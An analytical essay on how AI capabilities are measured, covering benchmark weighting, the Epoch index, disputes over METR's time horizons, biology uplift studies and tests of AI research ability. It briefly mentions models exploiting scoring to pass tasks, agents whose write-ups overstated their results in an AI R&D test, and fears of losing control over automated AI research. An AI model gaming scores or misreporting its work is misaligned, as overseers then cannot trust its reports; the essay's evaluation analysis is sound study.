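There is a good argument that the weights in a composite score often matter little. If many tests draw on the same general ability, almost any good selection of them will put people in nearly the same order. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who developed the idea of general intelligence, called this the "indifference of the indicator".

In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests become more and more alike as the number of tests grows, provided that no few tests dominate. The effect is already strong with only four categories. Suppose they have equal spreads and every pair has the same correlation. The table shows how closely a weighted total then correlates with a plain average:

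| Correlation between categories | Weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | Weights of 85, 5, 5 and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that when people predict an outcome such as a student's grades from several measures, weighting the measures equally often works nearly as well as calculating the best weights. He thought the skill was in choosing the measures, which fits Sha and Zhao's conclusion about benchmarks. Unlike Dawes, though, the maker of a general intelligence index usually has no real outcomes to check the results against.

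The Open LLM Leaderboard is a good test of the argument on AI data. Across all 4,576 models, every pair of its six benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for about 76% of the variation in scores. This is why nearly all pairs of models kept their order when Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro. The weights hardly matter if an evaluator wants to know whether a recent 70-billion-parameter model is better than a tiny old one.

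The argument is weaker for models that are close in ability. Sha and Zhao calculated an "effective dimensionality", which would be 1 if all six benchmarks ranked the models alike and 6 if they were unrelated and varied equally. It was 1.40 among fairly strong models and 2.52 among the strongest, perhaps because their developers had trained them for different things. In a smaller set of 188 well-known models, scores on mathematics and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64, so giving more weight to mathematics would favour different models from giving more weight to MuSR.

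Weights therefore have the most influence on the comparison between the leading models, which gets the most attention. Two sets of weights can produce totals that correlate at 0.99 and still rank different models first.

### Letting a statistical model choose the weights

If benchmarks mostly reflect one ability, a statistical model can estimate that ability and set the weights itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, works like this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, describes the method, which resembles item response theory (IRT) but treats whole benchmarks as the items. In simplified form, an AI model's score s on a benchmark follows

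log(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d)

where θ and d are capability and difficulty, as in the Rasch model, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply its scores rise with capability. The method estimates all three together from whatever scores are available. Two AI models that never took the same benchmark can be compared if other models link their benchmarks. A new, harder benchmark doesn't drag the scores down either, since the method allows for its difficulty.

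The benchmarks are weighted even though nobody assigns the weights by hand. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a closely related scale with a random error term of the same size for every benchmark. Once the slopes and difficulties are fixed, the best estimate of θ is a weighted average of the values each benchmark implies, with weights proportional to the squared slope, a², so a benchmark with twice the slope counts four times as much.

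A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores closely follow the capability estimated from all the benchmarks together. As with choosing items by discrimination, a sound writing test that ranks models differently will therefore get little weight if most of the benchmarks test coding and mathematics. The evaluator still influences the result by choosing which benchmarks to include.

The method also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, and that a benchmark's difficulty and slope are the same for old and new models. The second assumption fails if newer models have trained on the benchmark. Missing scores could also skew the estimates, because developers choose which results to publish. Developers reported 26% of the scores in Zhu's data, which come largely from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the same work, describes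 the method as an early attempt.

Even if all the assumptions hold, equal steps on the scale may not be equal amounts of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, notes that progress looks roughly like a straight line on the Epoch index and like an exponential curve when measured by time horizons. It argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Readers may prefer whichever version matches the kind of progress they already expect, steady or explosive.

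### The same ranking with a different rate of change

Zhu's study of how fast AI was getting cheaper, first published in August 2026 and revised in November, shows how much the spacing of such a scale can matter. Tracking each model's posted price gives a decline of only about 7% a year. But new models often cost about as much as older ones and can do more, so Zhu estimated how the price of a fixed level of capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

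Ten benchmarks, called anchors, linked older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for differential item functioning between models released in different years, and six showed it. Newer models may have trained on those six, but models from different years also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks.

The ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The estimated fall in prices changed much more. Zhu calculated it with three methods of handling error in the capability estimates:

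| Method | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method specified in advance | 0.51 (a 40% fall) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| No correction for error | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |

The method specified in advance gives a difference of 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it doesn't establish any change. The intervals for the other two differences exclude zero. The method specified in advance is known to understate the link between capability and price, which would also shrink the difference, but Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

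The rankings could stay the same while the rate changed because a ranking ignores the size of the gaps. Removing the suspect anchors, with no correction for error, roughly halved the extra price associated with one unit of capability. The average gain in capability over the period hardly changed, so it was worth about half as much in money, and the estimated fall in the price of capability was smaller.

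The choice of anchors here matters little for judging which model is better. But the 0.998 doesn't measure the distances between models, so readers can't rely on it to judge how fast AI is improving or getting cheaper.

Zhu also made one important choice after seeing results. The first version of the study included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. Zhu later found that the apparent drop in August came from a change in the source of the prices, since the typical model present in both months had kept the same price. The revised study ends in July, which overrode a decision rule Zhu had set earlier. A researcher's expectations could influence a choice like this, but Zhu explained the change and published both figures, so readers can judge it.

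## The dispute over METR's time horizon

Zhu's price study showed that a scale can rank models reliably and still leave their rate of progress in doubt. The most widely quoted measure of that rate is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR's first chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. People have used the chart to forecast when AI will automate research and to argue for slowing AI down.

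### From tasks to hours

METR gives every task a length, which is the time skilled people need to complete it. A model attempts each task several times, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Rasch model, but METR assumes that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of human time, rather than estimating it from the pattern of answers.

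When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and β is 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

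The mix of tasks at each length therefore affects the horizon. If METR had left out half of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, its success rate at that length would have been about 60% instead of 50%. If the same were true at every length and β were 1, the horizon would rise by half, to nearly three and a half hours.

Many of the tasks come in families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that has no similar tasks. The family would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same as the single task if all families had equal weight. The square root is a rule of thumb that falls between the two.

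### Which tasks METR chose

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in January 2026 that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The choice of tasks therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress. Kwa acknowledged that this could bias the selection, even though METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models.

The bias could go in either direction. This way of choosing tasks, like a difficulty filter, will tend to make today's models look weak. But METR also needs tasks that a program can mark, and these tend to favour models. Kwa thought it was hard to make such tasks without overestimating real-world performance at least a little. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

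In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

The new version changed the estimated doubling time of the horizon, depending on the period:

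| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The drop from 109 to 89 days may sound small, but it is the difference between horizons growing about tenfold a year and about seventeenfold. (The figure since 2019 hardly moved partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.)

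The recent trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and called this a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria." The new version also covered only 14 of the 33 models in the old one, so the new tasks may not fully explain the steeper trend.

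There is no sign that METR chose the tasks to get a faster trend, and the new horizons generally fell within the old error bars. But without a fixed rule for choosing tasks, nobody can say which of the two recent trends is right. Someone who expects explosive progress can quote a doubling time of 89 days from METR's own figures, and a sceptic can quote one of 196 days.

METR also chooses which models to measure. It has limited staff time and says its chart is not a complete record. In August 2026 the chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

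### How far one model's horizon can move

In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry tested how much the results depended on the analysis. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

This table applies the changes that METR published to that horizon. Where Barry gave only a percentage for recent models, the hours are approximate:

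| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Use another reasonable curve | As low as 8 hours |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Counting the short tasks as solved improves the model's results but, oddly, shortens its 50% horizon. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so even occasional failures flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task. Barry therefore tried about ten other curves, and most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons.

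The descriptions and solutions of 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public. Leaving these tasks out changes most models' time horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts on four of them, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry noted that Opus 4.6 was especially good at optimization tasks like these, and suspected that the result mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. This explanation seems reasonable, but it means a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the published horizon.

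METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. This tended to raise strong models' horizons and lower weak models' horizons, which made progress look faster. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR deserves credit for publishing a correction that lowered its most quoted numbers.

METR also routinely checks both passes and failures. It looks for runs in which a model passed by exploiting the scoring, and it checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. This is better than checking only passes or only failures, though it isn't the same as checking a random sample of both.

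Barry thought the choice of tasks was a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. By then the suite was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

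Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too low. She did not take the 12 hours literally, but thought it implausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

### Whose hours?

The people who attempt METR's tasks, whom METR calls baseliners, act as a norm sample. A slower group would give every model a longer horizon even if the models stayed the same. The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

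In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that these times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited the baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and most tasks in the original study had only a few successful attempts. It paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked slowly earned more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Witkin is probably right that this gave most people little reason to hurry, but nobody has measured how much the pay scheme slowed them down.

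His most striking evidence comes from METR's own paper. METR gave baseliners some real issues from its own code and found that the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes.

METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. It says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. METR's standard tasks need little background knowledge, so the gap between newcomers and experts should be smaller on them than on tasks from its own codebase. METR's hours may be about right for a manager choosing between a model and a new contractor, but a manager choosing between a model and an experienced colleague should expect a much shorter horizon.

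Other choices make the human times too short. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours. Kwa said METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He acknowledged that counting those attempts as evidence of a longer task would lengthen the measured times.

The method of averaging also matters. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives very long times less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would make METR's times about 25% longer overall.

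An evaluator's expectations could easily affect the result through these choices. Someone who thought Opus 4.6 was overrated could use only private tasks and divide the human times by five to represent experienced staff, which would give a horizon of about an hour and a half. Someone who thought it was underrated could keep all the tasks and use ordinary averages, which would give about 15 hours. Both could give sensible reasons for their choices, though the division by five is the hardest to defend because METR observed a fivefold difference on only a few issues.

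### Does the error change the trend?

METR's main defence is that its trend matters more than any single horizon. If every human time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time is unchanged. The error affects only the date at which models reach a given level. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling that date would move by just under two years.

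Witkin replies that the error may vary by task. Specialists might save little time on a one-minute task but a great deal on a ten-hour one. METR would then have overestimated the lengths of long tasks by a larger factor, making its trend too steep.

Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would change the trend, but the effect over the whole chart is limited. Kwa points out that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the estimates for the longest tasks are five times too high and those for the shortest are correct. The true span is then about 11 doublings, so a measured doubling time of 7 months should be about 8.5 months, which is still very fast.

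The same kind of error distorts the measured growth rate more over a short period. Suppose horizons really rise from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings. If the long tasks are recorded as twice their true length, horizons seem to rise to 16 hours, and the doubling time appears to be 91 days instead of 122. Most long tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

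Witkin also argues that models may have seen many of the tasks or their solutions in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that the original study took from METR's main software collection. Eleven of these had tasks with public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. METR's test with private tasks suggests that this made little difference for most models, but METR excluded a narrower group of tasks than Witkin was worried about, so the test doesn't fully settle the matter.

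Witkin's other argument is about how realistic the tasks are. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that most of its tasks lack, and no model in the original study solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, and it would have been a fairer one for readers who wanted to know how useful those models were at work. But the models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and a success rate at one date can't show how fast models are improving.

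METR has found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields. Horizons for mathematics were about as long as those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Witkin responded in a comment on Transformer that those studies share the weaknesses of METR's original work, since many of their figures for how long tasks take people are guesses and companies train models for the same benchmarks. Shared weaknesses make the agreement between the studies less convincing.

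### Testing the curve with other methods

A LessWrong post from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, suggests that the steady doubling is almost built into the method. METR assumes a logistic curve, mostly adds models that are likely to set a new record, and uses the kinds of tasks developers are trying to improve on. If each new model solves one more long task, the horizon will keep rising along the trend line.

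A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that almost any curve would put the 50% point in about the same place. The more important choice is the logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 to 2 hours counts as much as going from 8 to 16. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, but the scale doesn't create the growth. If horizons had grown by a fixed number of minutes a year, the line on METR's chart would have flattened over time.

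Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption about difficulty. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and they used METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. In simplified form, their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method requires f to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it. In one version they also used IRT to let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

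They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve was nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason for the flat stretch is that, in METR's recordings of its baseliners, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Time spent that way is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model.

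Their methods predicted results on unseen task families better than the best version of METR's curve did on all 12 measures they tried, including equal weighting of tasks, equal weighting of families, and METR's square-root weighting. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

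Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of models' ability without converting them to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' ability has grown on these tasks, but the conversion into hours is less reliable, at least for short tasks.

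They did not dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use a model's release date to calculate its horizon, so the calculation alone can't produce a rising trend. But they assumed that METR's tasks were representative and the human times meaningful, so their study doesn't answer Witkin. They also noted that 29% of the tasks had no usable human measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The standard method treats each task's length as exactly known, whereas ErnestScribbler accounted for the small number of human attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed.

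The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger baseliners did work on them, an ordinary professional would need longer on those tasks than METR recorded, so the true trend would be steeper. Witkin suspects an error in the opposite direction, and nobody has yet shown which error is larger.

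A stable past trend still doesn't determine the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Forecasters therefore have to supply part of the answer themselves. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project, whose model for forecasting AI progress has a setting for how quickly each further doubling becomes easier. The data do little to determine this setting, but changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

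### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days in version 1.1, but the tasks and models have changed, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

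The longer tasks remove the old ceiling of about 16 hours. But METR has to estimate how long people would need for many of them, and Barry had found such estimates noisy. For 80% of the tasks he could check, the estimate was within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task listed as a week's work might take a day and a half or a month. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that, on longer tasks, difficulty might not keep rising steadily with the time people need.

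The tasks that need judgement address a different weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, based on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs reportedly considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

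These results support the view that METR's original suite favoured what models do best, and METR deserves credit for adding tasks that models do badly. The results don't show how large the gap is. If designs are scored only on whether the evaluation is useful, one that nearly meets the standard counts the same as a worthless one. It would also help if the researchers didn't know which designs came from models.

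The update's title refers to AI research and development, but a time horizon doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. METR studied that separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Horizons on companies' own work

The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam compared the time horizons implied by benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). He used 80% horizons, the length of task on which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

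The benchmark side of this comparison estimates METR's horizon from those models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than using METR's own measurements of them. For the leading models on September 1, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

A gap that large is unlikely to come from the conversion alone, but part of it could come from using 80% horizons. From METR's formula,

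80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1, 15 minutes when β is 0.5, and less than 3 minutes when β is 0.3. Real work varies more than a test suite, so human time probably predicts success less well there, which would make β lower. The gap between benchmarks and real work could therefore be much smaller for the 50% horizon than for the 80% horizon.

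Impossible tasks would make the difference even larger. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible because the instructions are unclear or the model lacks access to something, no model can reliably reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Kwa had made a similar point about faulty tasks in benchmarks, which can push a 99% horizon to zero. The choice of people also matters. If the companies estimate human time from staff who know the code, their estimates will be shorter than the times of METR's baseliners, perhaps several times shorter.

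METR itself rejects the popular reading of its chart, in which a one-week horizon means that a company can hand a model a week of an employee's work, and Naam's comparison suggests that this reading is wrong by a wide margin. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart would predict. This is useful evidence about the rate of progress in real work, but it covers four months at one company, and a change in what staff ask the models to do could have affected it.

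Even if all these objections are right, models have improved extremely fast on self-contained software tasks. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of about 91. Errors in the human times could account for that whole increase only if the times for long tasks were about 91 times too long compared with those for short ones, and no known error is close to that size. The exact doubling time since 2024 is less certain because it depends on long tasks that few people have completed. A single model's horizon is uncertain by at least a factor of two, so small differences between leading models mean very little.

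## Choosing tasks that stand for a dangerous capability

Evaluators can test whether a model fixes software by giving it software to fix, but they can't test whether it would help someone start an epidemic by having someone try, because that would be a crime. Unless someone does try, they also have no outcome to compare test results with, whereas Jensen could compare test scores with school grades. Evaluators therefore use stand-in tasks that are safe but seem to need the same skills. For biology, these are mostly questions about laboratory work.

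Safety evaluators also track how well models do AI research, because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors until people lose control of the process. AI research is legal and happens every day, but it is so varied that evaluators still have to choose which parts to test.

### From a score to a claim about risk

Suppose a model does well on a set of biology questions. To conclude that it makes an attack more likely, an evaluator has to assume several other things:

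1. The score reflects what the model can do, and not memorized answers.
2. The questions need the same skills as the dangerous work.
3. Someone who can do the separate parts can also complete the whole.
4. The model helps a real person do the work, and helps more than a search engine would.
5. Somebody would try, and safeguards or a lack of materials wouldn't stop them.

To conclude from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators have to assume that the model didn't fail because of poor prompting or because it refused to answer.

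Scores on separate tasks can overstate a person's chance of completing a whole project and understate how much assistance improves that chance. If a project has ten stages and a person succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the chance of completing all ten is only 11%. Assistance that raises success at each stage to 90% raises the chance of completing the project to 35%, about three times as high.

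### Ruling a capability out or showing that it is present

In a rule-out evaluation, evaluators take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. This works only if a model with the capability would almost always pass, so the cautious choice is an easy test made of steps that the dangerous activity requires, with good tools, several attempts and generous marking. To show that a capability is present, evaluators need a test that a model without it would almost always fail. The cautious choice is then a long, realistic task that the model has never seen, with strong experts for comparison.

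Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The table shows how an easy test and a hard one would change that estimate:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 95% | 30% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 60% | 2% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it passes | 28% | 79% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it fails | 3% | 15% |

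There is reason for concern when a model passes a hard test for a dangerous capability, and reason for reassurance when it fails even an easy one. Passing an easy test or failing a hard one is weak evidence either way. People can still use these results to support what they already expect, by choosing a very hard test to make a model look safe or an easy one to make it look dangerous.

Easy tests also stop being useful once every new model passes them, because they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In a November 2025 thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk observed that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. He thought they provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research. He didn't claim that the acceleration had arrived, and he suspected that Anthropic's staff overstated how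 much AI was speeding them up.

Anthropic later acknowledged similarly, in its August 2026 risk report, that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, and lowered its confidence in its assessment, according to Benzinga (2026). In its February report, Anthropic had still concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion. This criticism doesn't show that the risk was high, since passing an easy test in the example above raises the estimate only from 20% to 28%.

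### Virology questions and laboratory work

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Dozens of virologists contributed, and the questions draw on practical knowledge that people mostly learn by working in a lab. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

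A human baseline of 22% looks strangely low for people working in their own field. One reason is the choice of items, because a good virologist may be unable to answer a question about another laboratory's know-how. The marking is also strict, since the test-taker must select every correct statement on a list and no incorrect ones. If a list has five statements, a person who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right 22% of the time. At 85% per statement, that rises to 44%, so a lead of 11 points per statement would look like twice the ability. The model would still be ahead under more lenient marking, but the 22% doesn't mean that virologists fail at most of their work, where they can ask colleagues and try again.

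The test is also a poor way to rule out danger if the pass mark is the expert average of 22%. A model that scored lower might still be useful to a beginner, who knows far less than a virologist.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps in the chain by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

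So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect on completion. AI would have had to raise the completion rate to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't exclude a modest benefit.

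*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some of the models' ability was lost when novices used them. AI seems to help much more with tasks that end with an answer on a screen than with tasks that require someone to make an experiment work.

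The virology scores and the laboratory trial both concern models from 2025, and current models are far more capable. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That is a decision about precautions, and it doesn't show how novices would do if someone repeated the trial today.

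### Designing experiments for AI research

Tests of the ability to do AI research also depend heavily on the choice of task. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty kinds of task involved in AI research, in six categories, and most evaluations cover only a few. In the autumn of 2026, four attempts to measure this ability produced results that seem hard to reconcile.

The most favourable comparison with people came from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, separately from how well it writes code. The model therefore only describes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, does all the programming. The research problem is fixed, as is the computing budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

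Twenty-four specialists worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, a cautious choice for showing that a capability is present. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the baseline, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

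The test leaves out coding and the choice of which problem to study. Its tasks also have scores that a program can calculate quickly, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this may overstate progress. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and they sensibly treated the refusal as missing data, since it doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Excluding that task entirely changed the ratio only from 2.30 to 2.25.

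The same runs support two different claims about the rate of progress. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, when measured by computing time. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by final scores.

Diminishing returns could produce this difference. Suppose the best expert scores 1, and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1. A model that uses computing time twice as efficiently as the expert scores 1.1, and one that uses it four times as efficiently scores 1.2. The second model is twice as efficient as the first, but its score is only 9% higher. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether computing time is what limits researchers.

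The choice greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive substitution and published both trends.

People did better than AI on another test of research "taste". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. This was a reasonable way to get a usable answer key, but it also raised the human score by favouring pairs on which people agreed.

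TasteVal scores a model on whether its experiments work, while TASTE scores it on whether it agrees with human researchers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks on TASTE whenever it correctly disagreed with them. TASTE therefore couldn't identify such a model, though there is no sign that Fable 5 is one.

### Inventing a method

In Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, agents try to invent a new way of training AI models, which is much harder than improving a score through a series of experiments (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the two main models had never seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude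 Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully match it.

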